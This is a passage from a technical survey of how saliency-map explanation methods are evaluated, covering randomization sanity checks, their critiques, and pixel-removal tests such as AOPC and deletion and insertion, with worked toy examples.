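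Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. In the maps for Inception v3 and a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. In the label test, many signs also changed, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that someone who only looked at the pictures could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

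### Signs and absolute values

The four-pixel model, with input (4, 2, 1, 0.1), shows how one pair of maps can look both identical and opposite. Replacing its weights w with −w makes every pixel that counted for the class count against it, and the score goes from 2.9 to −2.9. The table also includes a third, arbitrary set of weights.

| Weights | Gradient × input | Rank correlation with the original, absolute values | Rank correlation with the original, signed |
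|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1), the original | (4, −2, 1, −0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−4, 2, −1, 0.1) | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1.2, −0.9, 0.4) | (2, 2.4, −0.9, 0.04) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

With absolute values, a model and its exact opposite produce the same map. Even the arbitrary weights give a correlation of 0.8, because pixel brightness, which is the same in every row, largely determines the order.

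Researchers disagreed about this before the conference paper appeared. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks gave similar maps. They measured similarity with rank correlation on 200 images per dataset. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note on that paper that for their method the finding came from two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and counting pixels that must be zero in both maps.

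With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These shared zeros all sit at the bottom of both rankings and raise the correlation. If a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation in a large image works out at about

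3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

when tied pixels get their average rank. For q = 0.5 this is 0.86, and for q = 0.8 it is 0.98. So two unrelated networks would appear to have almost the same MNIST map. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero.

They then repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to 0.0. When they took absolute values and counted only the non-black pixels, it fell sharply after they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They attribute the remaining 0.4 to multiplying by the input image. When they multiplied the same image by two random vectors and compared the absolute values, the average correlation was 0.424, so 0.4 is about the lowest score the method could get. They also point out that the sum of the map's entries, which tracks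 the class score, approached zero as they randomized the network, but rescaling each map for display hides this.

The objection is right that the MNIST correlations are very little evidence about the network, but it is less successful as a defence of the pictures. Few pixels in a photograph are exactly at the baseline value, yet the junco's outline survived in the ImageNet maps. The leftover 0.4 also measures how much of the map is just the image. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, and they say they have not shown that the methods are trustworthy. They agree that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers, and they recommend showing positive and negative values in separate colour channels.

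The conference paper reported both kinds of rank correlation and showed maps in two colours, one for each sign. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that rescaling hides the sum of an integrated gradients map, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the picture. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on whether the user reads the signs, which change with the network, or looks at a one-colour heat map, which stays mostly the same when the network's weights are replaced.

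The signed measure is also easy to satisfy. If a program multiplied each pixel's brightness by +1 or −1 at random, with new signs for each network, the signed correlation between its maps would be about zero. On Inception v3, the signed curves for the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients coincided, even though the three methods' pictures behaved very differently.

### Making the classes compete for pixels

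Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove traces of the image from gradient × input maps by comparing the maps of different classes. They drew maps of a handwritten 3 for several logits of a network trained on MNIST, and the 3 was visible in all of them. Features that appear in every class's map probably come from the image and have little to do with the class.

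Their method, competitive gradient × input, computes a map for every class. In the chosen class's map, it keeps a positive score only if that score is higher than the pixel's scores for all other classes, and a negative score only if it is lower than all of them. It sets the rest to zero. For example, suppose the four-pixel model has a "dog" map of (4, −2, 1, −0.1) and a "cat" map of (1, −4, 1.5, 0.1). The dog map keeps its first score, because 4 is more than 1, and its last, because −0.1 is less than 0.1. The other two become zero, so the result is (4, 0, 0, −0.1).

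Comparing a pixel's scores between classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the entries of a gradient × input map sum exactly to the logit, so Gupta and Arora treat each entry as a pixel's contribution to the class's score. The ImageNet classifier VGG-19 has bias terms, but Gupta and Arora found that, for a randomly selected image, the sum of the map still increased roughly linearly with the logit.

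The method passes the parameter test because its map keeps far fewer pixels when the network is randomized. In a randomized network, each of the k classes is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest score for a pixel, and a class keeps the pixel in either case. Gupta and Arora say that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k, but this counts only one of the two cases. The chosen class should keep about 2/k of the pixels, which is still only 0.2% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In a trained network, the highest logit is well above the others, often by a factor of two to four in their experience, so its map keeps many more pixels.

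On VGG-19, randomizing any single layer left the competitive map of a bird almost blank, while plain gradient × input still showed the bird each time. Applying the same competition to LRP maps on VGG-16 removed much of the bird but not all. The label test used a network trained to more than 98% accuracy on shuffled MNIST labels. The digit disappeared from the competitive map but stayed in the ordinary one.

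These comparisons, made by eye on a few images, show that the map now depends on the weights, but not that the pixels remaining in a trained network's map are the ones that mattered. Which pixels remain also depends on which other classes are on the list. A pixel that strongly supports "beagle" may be missing from the beagle map because it supports "basset hound" slightly more.

### Leaving out the multiplication, in images and text

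A simpler remedy is to skip the multiplication by the input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − b). On an Inception network, only the maps without the factor looked random from the third stage of cascading randomization onwards. With the factor, the SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost twice as high. The factor does not depend on the network, so the extra similarity comes from the image.

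Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the test on text, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. To give each word a single score, they added up the integrated gradients over its embedding. Here the maps changed as soon as the researchers randomized the top layer, with or without the factor. Their explanation is that embeddings have no visible structure that the factor could carry into the map, and that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

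They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization in text than in images, but the evidence is mixed because they mainly compared image maps using SSIM and text maps using cosine similarity, which takes signs into account. When they used Spearman's rank correlation for both, the typical value was close to zero for each, although it varied more in text. Their practical advice is to compare maps drawn with and without the factor, which does not depend on the difference between text and images.

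### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied both tests to networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. For these networks, a saliency map can explain either the class of a box or the position of one of its sides. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. For the parameter test they used 15 images and rated each combination by eye on six features, such as whether the randomized network's map still looked like an edge drawing. They also computed SSIM.

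EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5 with every saliency method. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

These results have an explanation that is at least partly simpler: EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove. It therefore reduces to the plain gradient, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, and it passed on this detector for that reason. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps had a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high even as the pattern moved across the image.

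The paper is also inconsistent about what passed. According to its results section, all the methods pass the parameter test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test, however, used only a version of SSD, trained on sonar images of marine debris. The study reasonably demonstrates that a verdict on one architecture may not carry over to another, but its verdicts on particular detectors need checking.

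### What a failure proves and what a pass does not

A method fails these tests when the network changes but the map does not. Adebayo and colleagues argue that this rules the method out for any task that depends on what changed. If an accurate network and a useless one produce the same map, the map cannot help an engineer debug either one. If the map stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled labels, it cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels. It might still contain information about the architecture, which both networks share, but few people use saliency maps to study architecture.

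The argument holds only if the two networks respond to different things in the image, and for some images they may not. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images in the original experiments confound the test. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, any network's response must come from the digit, so similar maps may be correct for both networks. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld combined several objects or parts of objects in each image to control the relevant region, and guided backpropagation then passed. A failure on simple images is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. This problem does not affect the class experiments on guided backpropagation, which compared maps for different logits of one network.

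Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. An edge drawing has a similarity of exactly 1 and correctly fails. But fresh random noise has a similarity of about 0, the best possible result, even though it explains nothing. One of the NIPS reviewers made the general point that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from a passed randomization test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces a variant of the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines them by learned weighting. In this variant, each logit is a sum of contributions from the patches, and these contributions form the saliency map. Under cascading randomization, the absolute rank and Pearson correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 and levelled off.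 Jeanneret and colleagues take this low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random noise would have had even lower similarity. The architecture is a better argument for their maps, because the contributions add up to the logit by construction, although each patch's weight still depends on the other patches.

Randomizing a layer is also a very crude change. A method might respond to it and still give the same map for two working classifiers, one that recognizes dogs by their faces and one that recognizes them by the grass behind them. Gupta and Arora suggest looking for subtler checks that do less damage to the network.

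## What the randomization score measures besides dependence on the weights

Guided backpropagation did badly in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues because its maps barely changed when they replaced a network's weights with random ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran the randomization test and another kind of test on the same networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods on the randomization test and better on the other. The researchers, who include several of LRP's inventors, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they object to treating how much a map changes as a measure of how good a method is.

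### Two tests that disagree

Binder and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For the randomization test, they used the cascading version and scored it by SSIM, so a low score counted as good. For the other test, they left the network alone and altered the image:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
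2. Find the 30 square regions where the saliency map has the highest average score.
3. Replace these regions one at a time with the same regions of the blurred copy, and record the probability of the class after each replacement.

If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the probability should fall quickly. The squares were 15 pixels wide in one version and 8 in another, so all 30 cover at most 13% or 4% of a 224 × 224 image. Blurring removes texture but roughly keeps the colours, so the altered image is less unlike the network's training images than one with blacked-out squares.

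The probability fell much further with guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. The result for guided backpropagation is clearest on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, because EfficientNet-B0 uses Swish units instead of ReLUs.

We can't tell from this disagreement which test is at fault. Blurring a patch of clear sky changes almost nothing, while blurring fur or a sharp outline changes a lot. A map that marks edges will therefore give high scores to the patches that blurring damages most, even if it was made without the network. Guided backpropagation draws something close to an edge map, and Binder and colleagues did not compare it with a real one. Its resemblance to an edge map may explain some of its success, separately from the general faults of tests that remove pixels. But their criticisms of the randomization score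 don't depend on the blurring test being right.

### Noise lowers the similarity score

SSIM compares two maps, A and B, one small patch at a time. For each patch it calculates

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ_A and μ_B are the average values in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, and σ_AB the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

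Suppose the covariance is zero or positive. Binder and colleagues prove that the expected size of this score is then smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is on average for two unrelated patches. The first factor can never exceed 1, so at zero covariance the score is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011, so a map of random noise can get a nearly perfect score. Random noise can also score almost perfectly on rank correlation and on the squared difference between two maps after each is scaled to a mean square of 1. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps that average zero, and Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

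Noise also improves the score of a map that has some other content. Imagine a program that draws the edges of the image and adds fresh noise each time it runs. If the edges have variance s and the noise has variance n, the correlation between two runs is

s / (s + n)

The edge drawing alone scores 1. Adding noise with three times its variance lowers the score to 0.25, which makes the map look fairly sensitive to the weights even though the program never uses them.

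The gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Gradient × input inherits the effect, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad inherit it to a lesser degree. When the plain gradient gets a low SSIM, we can't tell how much of that comes from dependence on the weights and how much from noise. Unlike real noise, the plain gradient gives the same map every time for the same network and image, and each value is the true slope of the class score, so its resemblance to noise doesn't make it uninformative.

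The bound also shows that SSIM depends heavily on how the maps are scaled. If one pixel is ten times as extreme as the rest, dividing the map by its largest value squeezes the other values together. In the example above, the variances would drop from 0.04 to 0.0004 and the bound would rise from 0.011 to 0.53. Two unrelated maps would then score about half as high as two identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues scaled by extreme values. Binder and colleagues criticize this because the largest value in a sample does not converge as the sample grows. They recommend dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared value, which is much more stable.

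### What survives random upper layers

Even a perfectly faithful method should not produce a completely different map after partial randomization, because parts of the network still behave as before. Binder and colleagues give three reasons for this.

The randomization score also depends on what the lower layers pass on, because the upper layers can respond only to that. If changing a pixel doesn't change the lower layers' output, it can't change the logits, whatever the upper layers' weights are. A faithful map should give that pixel zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized, and these shared zeros make the two maps more similar.

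To illustrate this, the researchers kept the layers of a VGG-16 network up to layer 12 and randomized the rest five times. LRP maps of three photographs kept much of their structure. The outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick stayed visible, and a lake surface and the grass were still marked as unimportant. A map explaining only the activations at layer 12 showed a similar pattern. This is weak evidence that the maps should have stayed similar, though, because it uses LRP maps to defend LRP. The rule used in the convolutional layers gives extra weight to positive contributions, like the rules whose maps Sixt and colleagues found to ignore the later layers, so some of the structure could come from the method.

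Skip connections give a more convincing reason. A residual network such as ResNet-34 is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its weighted layers. Randomizing those layers leaves the copied input intact. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after. The two sets were clearly correlated, and this result does not depend on any saliency method. When they split an LRP map into the parts that passed through the skip connection and through the weights, only the weighted part changed much, and it was the smaller of the two.

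The network is therefore approximately a sum A(x; θ) + B(x), where θ is the randomized weights and B does not depend on them. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, its map of B should not change when θ is randomized. If the map of B has four times the variance of the map of A, and A's map becomes unrelated to what it was, the correlation between the full maps before and after randomization is 0.8. The formula is the same as for the edge drawing with noise, but here the stable part correctly describes the network. A method could get a lower score only by leaving out the map of B or by adding noise.

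The argument is strongest when the experimenter randomizes one layer inside a block. The cascading version of the test starts by randomizing the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses. The logits then immediately stop corresponding to the classes, although the activations in earlier layers are still intact.

That pattern is the subject of the third argument, which applies to networks without skip connections too. A unit in a randomized layer multiplies each incoming activation by a random weight and adds up the results. Suppose the incoming activations fall into n_L large ones and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times as big as any small one. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the two groups' sums are independent normal variables, and their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. When the large group's sum is positive, the probability that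 the small group's sum matches or exceeds it is at most

(1/π) × arctan(√(n_S / n_L) / K)

For a fivefold gap and groups of equal size, the formula gives about 6%. Binder and colleagues word the theorem as the probability that the large group's sum is positive and the small group overtakes it. That event is half as likely as the formula gives, so the formula is correct for the probability that the small group overtakes the large one, given that the large group's sum is positive.

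Group size matters, as the table shows for K = 5. Many small activations can together contribute as much as a few large ones, but their average contribution is rarely as large. The average better indicates how bright a region looks in a map.

| Small activations for each large one | Small group's sum overtakes, at most | Small group's average overtakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
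| 10 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 35.2% | 0.6% |

Binder and colleagues also estimated these probabilities from the activations of the three trained networks on 1,000 images. They compared the top 5%, 10% or 15% of activations in each layer with groups from the bottom half, and found that the bottom groups rarely overtook the top ones. In some layers of ResNet-50 the probability was almost zero, because nearly all activations in the bottom half were zero.

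To get from activations to maps, they need methods that give a larger score to an input that contributes more to a unit. They prove that gradient × input, one family of LRP rules and Shapley values (a cost-sharing rule from economics that averages over orderings) have this property. The plain gradient does not. If a unit receives activations 5 and 1 with weights 1 and 2, the contributions are 5 and 2 but the gradients are 1 and 2. The same example shows that guided backpropagation lacks the property too. The theorem therefore helps explain why LRP maps change little when the upper layers are randomized, but not why guided backpropagation maps also change little. The better explanation for those is still the partial reconstruction of the photograph that Nie and colleagues described.

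The researchers suggest correcting the test by measuring change only at pixels to which the network responds, or by removing the contribution of skip connections before comparing maps. Either correction has to be worked out separately for each architecture, so the test would lose its main attraction, that it applies to any network. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues add that a network with random upper layers is unlike any that people would use, so it is unclear what the test measures about a well-trained one. That is a fair objection to using the score to grade saliency methods. It matters less if the random network is only a control, because a control doesn't have to be realistic to show that a map ignores the weights.

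### When the task makes the maps agree

The choice of images can also make maps agree, as with the lone digits to which Yona and Greenfeld object. They express the problem as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the saliency map S. The map depends on the image and the network. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and also what the trained network has learned. There is therefore a second path between network and map, M ← T → X → S, and they conclude that the task confounds the comparison. Their corrected measure of how much training changes the map of an image x is

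Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

where M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

The graph does not quite justify the formula, because Λ(x) already holds the image fixed, which blocks the path through X. The task matters because it determines which trained network we compare with the random one. Training may change a map very little if the task requires the network to look at everything in the picture, and a lot if it requires the network to ignore something. This argument needs no causal graph and is enough to motivate the experiments.

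In the simplest one, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to say whether an image was incomplete. (They deleted the bottom half according to the text and the top half according to a figure caption.) They then drew guided backpropagation maps for ordinary MNIST images, with whole digits. The maps for this network looked clearly different from those for a random one.

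In another experiment, each digit image had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, was added, and a second learned to read the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy on test images. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

They also built a task from small ImageNet photographs of ten classes, split into two groups of five. Each image combined a photograph from each group, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. They trained an existing ResNet-18 further on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy (guessing would give 20%). For this model, both methods highlighted only the espresso. For a random ResNet-18 and for the ResNet-18 without the extra training, the methods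 highlighted both halves.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. They give example pictures but no similarity scores, so their evidence shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably it does. The examples still refute the strongest claim against the method, that its maps don't depend on the weights at all.

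Yona and Greenfeld's result is consistent with the finding of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every logit. Nie and colleagues kept one network and changed the logit, while Yona and Greenfeld trained a separate network for each task, which gave the networks different convolutional filters. A network that only has to recognize rectangles and circles can learn filters that respond weakly to digits. Guided backpropagation shows the image after the filters have removed parts of it, so it would show the shape and leave out the digit, whichever logit it started from.

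To settle the question, one could train a single network on both tasks, with some logits for shapes and others for digits, and compare its maps for "circle" and "7" on the same image. If Nie and colleagues are right, the two guided backpropagation maps should be nearly identical. One of Yona and Greenfeld's comparisons supports this prediction, if the ResNet-18 without extra training still had its ImageNet output layer. The network would then have had separate logits for espresso and baboon, yet its guided backpropagation map for "espresso" covered both. The plain gradient map did too, however, so this comparison doesn't favour one method over the other.

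An engineer could therefore use guided backpropagation to learn roughly which parts of an image a network's filters keep. The method would be much less useful for explaining why the network answered "espresso" rather than "baboon".

### Smoothing the maps before comparing them

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the ordinary tasks and tried to repair the score. Their smooth version of the parameter test addresses noise. For each image, it averages the maps of N noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing:

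ρ( (1/N) Σ_i e_i , (1/N) Σ_i ê_i )

Here e_i is the map of the i-th copy for the original network, ê_i is the map of the same copy for the randomized network, and ρ is a similarity measure, for which they use SSIM. They tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, beyond which the scores changed little.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of the gradient methods, which is a worse score. It barely changed the SSIM of guided backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺-rule. This is what one would expect if noise had been improving the gradient methods' scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine tenths of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes does not explain most of it.

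Smoothing also means that the result for the plain gradient no longer describes the map its users would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this and note that noisiness is arguably a property of a method that an evaluation should not hide.

Hedström and colleagues randomized from the first layer upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, because this destroys the strong activations that would otherwise survive. They also compared this order with the top-down one. In both, the network's accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, as soon as they had randomized one layer. But the SSIM fell faster for every method when they went from the bottom up, and the guided backpropagation and z⁺-rule maps, which had hardly reacted to random upper layers, changed noticeably.

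This fits the account of Nie and colleagues, since replacing the filters changes the map but replacing the classifier on top doesn't. It fits less well with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that randomizing any single layer of Inception v3 made little difference, so the size of the effect may depend on the network or on how the maps are scaled. The order of randomization changed the ranking of the methods only slightly.

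### Scoring the spread of values instead

The efficient version drops the comparison of pixels altogether. It draws one map e for the trained network and one map ê for a fully randomized network, and calculates how much more complex the second is:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram that sorts the map's values into 100 bins. It equals −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. It is zero if all pixels fall into one bin and largest if they are spread evenly across the bins. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of the network should also contain less information, which would appear as higher entropy.

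Suppose 90% of a map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.325. If the pixels are split equally between the two bins after randomization, the entropy is 0.693 and the score is 1.13. An edge drawing has the same histogram before and after randomization, so it scores exactly 0. Random noise also scores about 0, because a second sample of noise has nearly the same histogram as the first. This is an improvement over SSIM, which gives noise close to the best possible score.

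Hedström and colleagues checked this by including a map of uniform random noise alongside ten saliency methods. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The random map consistently ranked lower under the efficient test than under the original one, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP ranked slightly below it.

A real method can score below noise because the efficient score is negative when a map's entropy falls. If a map goes from an equal split to 90% and 10%, its score is −0.53, although the map has changed a great deal. A more serious weakness is that the histogram does not include pixel positions. If randomizing the network's weights moves the brightest 10% of a map from the dog to the grass, the histogram stays the same and the score is 0, as it is for the edge drawing. A large score shows that the mix of values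 changed, but the map might still highlight the same object.

The efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues had found. Hedström and colleagues present this as a different perspective on the original recommendations, but there may be a less favourable explanation. Guided backpropagation recovers more of the photograph on a random network than on a trained one, which would leave fewer values near zero and raise the entropy. The method may therefore have ranked high because it reproduced the photograph more completely when the network was random. Comparing the entropy of its maps with that of the photograph would help to settle this.

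No method ranked first in all four settings. The researchers also measured the reliability of the scores by checking whether small disturbances to the image or the network left the scores and rankings unchanged and whether large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reliability over 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods was 0.65 for the efficient test, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. The original was never the best of the three, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. These results modestly support the repairs, but they do not show whether the most reliable score measures faithfulness.

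### Ruling methods out without ranking them

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a binary test of whether randomization affects the map at all, not for choosing between methods. Their main arguments against ranking methods by this score seem sound, because a lower SSIM can come from noise and a faithful map of a partly intact network should keep some of its structure. The repaired scores don't support the original ranking either, since different methods score best on them.

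The binary test has the opposite problem, because almost everything passes it. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested passed, including guided backpropagation, because their maps changed to some degree when the network did. Only a map with no dependence on the network, such as an edge drawing, would fail. Even a map that explains nothing can pass. A program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and show the resulting noise, which would be the same every time for one network but would change completely if a single weight changed.

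A more useful pass/fail test starts from the change the user cares about. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should change the logit being explained, and someone looking for faults in the upper layers should randomize those layers. A method passes if its map changes more than it does under a change that hardly matters, such as slight noise in the image. A method that outputs fresh random noise fails because its maps differ equally in both cases, and one that only draws edges fails because its maps barely change in either. The test still sets only a minimum standard, but it can rule out a method for a particular purpose. Based on the evidence from Nie and colleagues, it rules out guided backpropagation for explaining the choice of class.

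## Removing the pixels a map ranks highest

Removal tests change the image and keep the network fixed, unlike randomization tests, which change the network. If the network relied on the pixels that a map ranks highest, the class score should fall faster when a program replaces those pixels than when it replaces random ones. The test needs no human labels and runs on any classifier. Its weakness is that the program has to fill each removed pixel with some other value, and the network responds to that value too.

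### Pixel flipping

The test began with black-and-white images. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, flipped pixels from one state to the other in order of their relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the procedure to colour photographs:

1. Cut the image into small square regions and sort them by saliency, highest first.
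2. Replace the pixels of the top region with random values and record the class score f.
3. Do the same to the next region, leaving the earlier damage in place, and continue for L steps.

They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × ⟨Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A large AOPC means the score dropped early.

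Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 × 9 pixels and stopped after 100 of them, having replaced 15.7% of the image. They tested every method on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places, and compared it with a random order. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, followed by DeconvNet. The plain gradient, which they converted to absolute values, came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random order.

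They attribute the SUN397 result to the classifier's training on MIT Places, which left it unfamiliar with the SUN397 photographs and made its gradients on them unreliable. But the same reasoning counts against the test, because if a network behaves oddly on ordinary photographs from another collection, its score for a photograph covered in squares of coloured noise is even harder to interpret.

AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues tracked a network during training on CIFAR-10, AOPC rose along with the network's accuracy. This makes AOPC a poor basis for comparing maps of different networks.

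### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions that most later papers use, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the original image, sets the next N pixels in the map's order to zero, records the probability of the class, and repeats until the whole image is zero. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

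The two tests use different replacement values. Insertion starts from a blurred canvas because, on a plain one, the edge of the restored region forms a shape, and the network might classify an oval region as a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This aim is a problem for the test, because blackening a pixel can fool the network even if the network had not relied on that pixel.

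The RISE paper also introduces a saliency method of the same name. It applies thousands of random masks to the image and averages them, weighting each by the probability the network gives the class when it sees the masked image. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Its masks dim parts of the image towards zero, much as deletion does, so the deletion test suits the method. The comparison included no random map, and none made without using the network, so it does not show how close to 0.108 such a map would have scored.

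Petsiuk and colleagues found better insertion scores on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but better (lower) deletion scores on VGG-16 for all four methods they tested. A likely reason for the lower deletion scores is that a less confident network starts from a lower probability, which leaves less area under the curve whatever the map looks like. Their remark that scores are better for ResNet-50, as one would expect of the more accurate network, therefore holds only for insertion.

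### Deletion on four pixels

In the four-pixel model, whose logit is 2.9, gradient × input gives (4, −2, 1, −0.1), so deletion removes pixel 1, then 3, then 4, then 2. Setting them to zero in that order takes the logit from 2.9 to −1.1, −2.1, −2.0 and finally 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

(2.9/2 − 1.1 − 2.1 − 2.0 + 0/2) / 4 = −0.94

The area can be negative because a logit, unlike a probability, has no lower limit.

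| Map | Order of removal | Logit after 0 to 4 removals | Deletion area (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2.9, −1.1, −2.1, −2.0, 0 | −0.94 | 3.36 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 2.9, −1.1, −1.0, −2.0, 0 | −0.66 | 3.14 |
| Brightness of the image | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.9, −1.1, 0.9, −0.1, 0 | 0.29 | 2.38 |
| Random order, on average | any | 2.9, 2.18, 1.45, 0.73, 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

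In a linear model with zero as the replacement value, no order of removing pixels lowers the output faster than gradient × input, which ranks the largest contributions first. The test therefore works as intended in this simplest case.

The brightness map achieves nearly half of gradient × input's improvement over chance, even though it doesn't use the weights. With absolute values, gradient × input does only as well as the brightness map, at 0.29, because it then ranks the pixels by brightness. The absolute value of the plain gradient is the same for all four pixels, so it does no better than chance.

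### Why a brightness map beats chance

The following derivation covers only linear models and does not come from any of these papers. If the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then pixel i's contribution to the logit S, w_i x_i, is zero on average whether the pixel is bright or dark. Brightness therefore does not seem to help find the pixels that support the class.

But a removal test does not pick a class at random. It almost always explains a class to which the network gave a high score. Each w_i and the logit are jointly normal, so the average of w_i, once we know that the logit equals s, is s × x_i / Σ_j x_j². Multiplying by x_i gives

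average contribution of pixel i, given S = s: s × x_i² / Σ_j x_j²

If s is positive, each pixel's average contribution is now positive and proportional to the square of its value. The contributions of bright pixels vary more, so bright pixels are the most likely cause of a high total.

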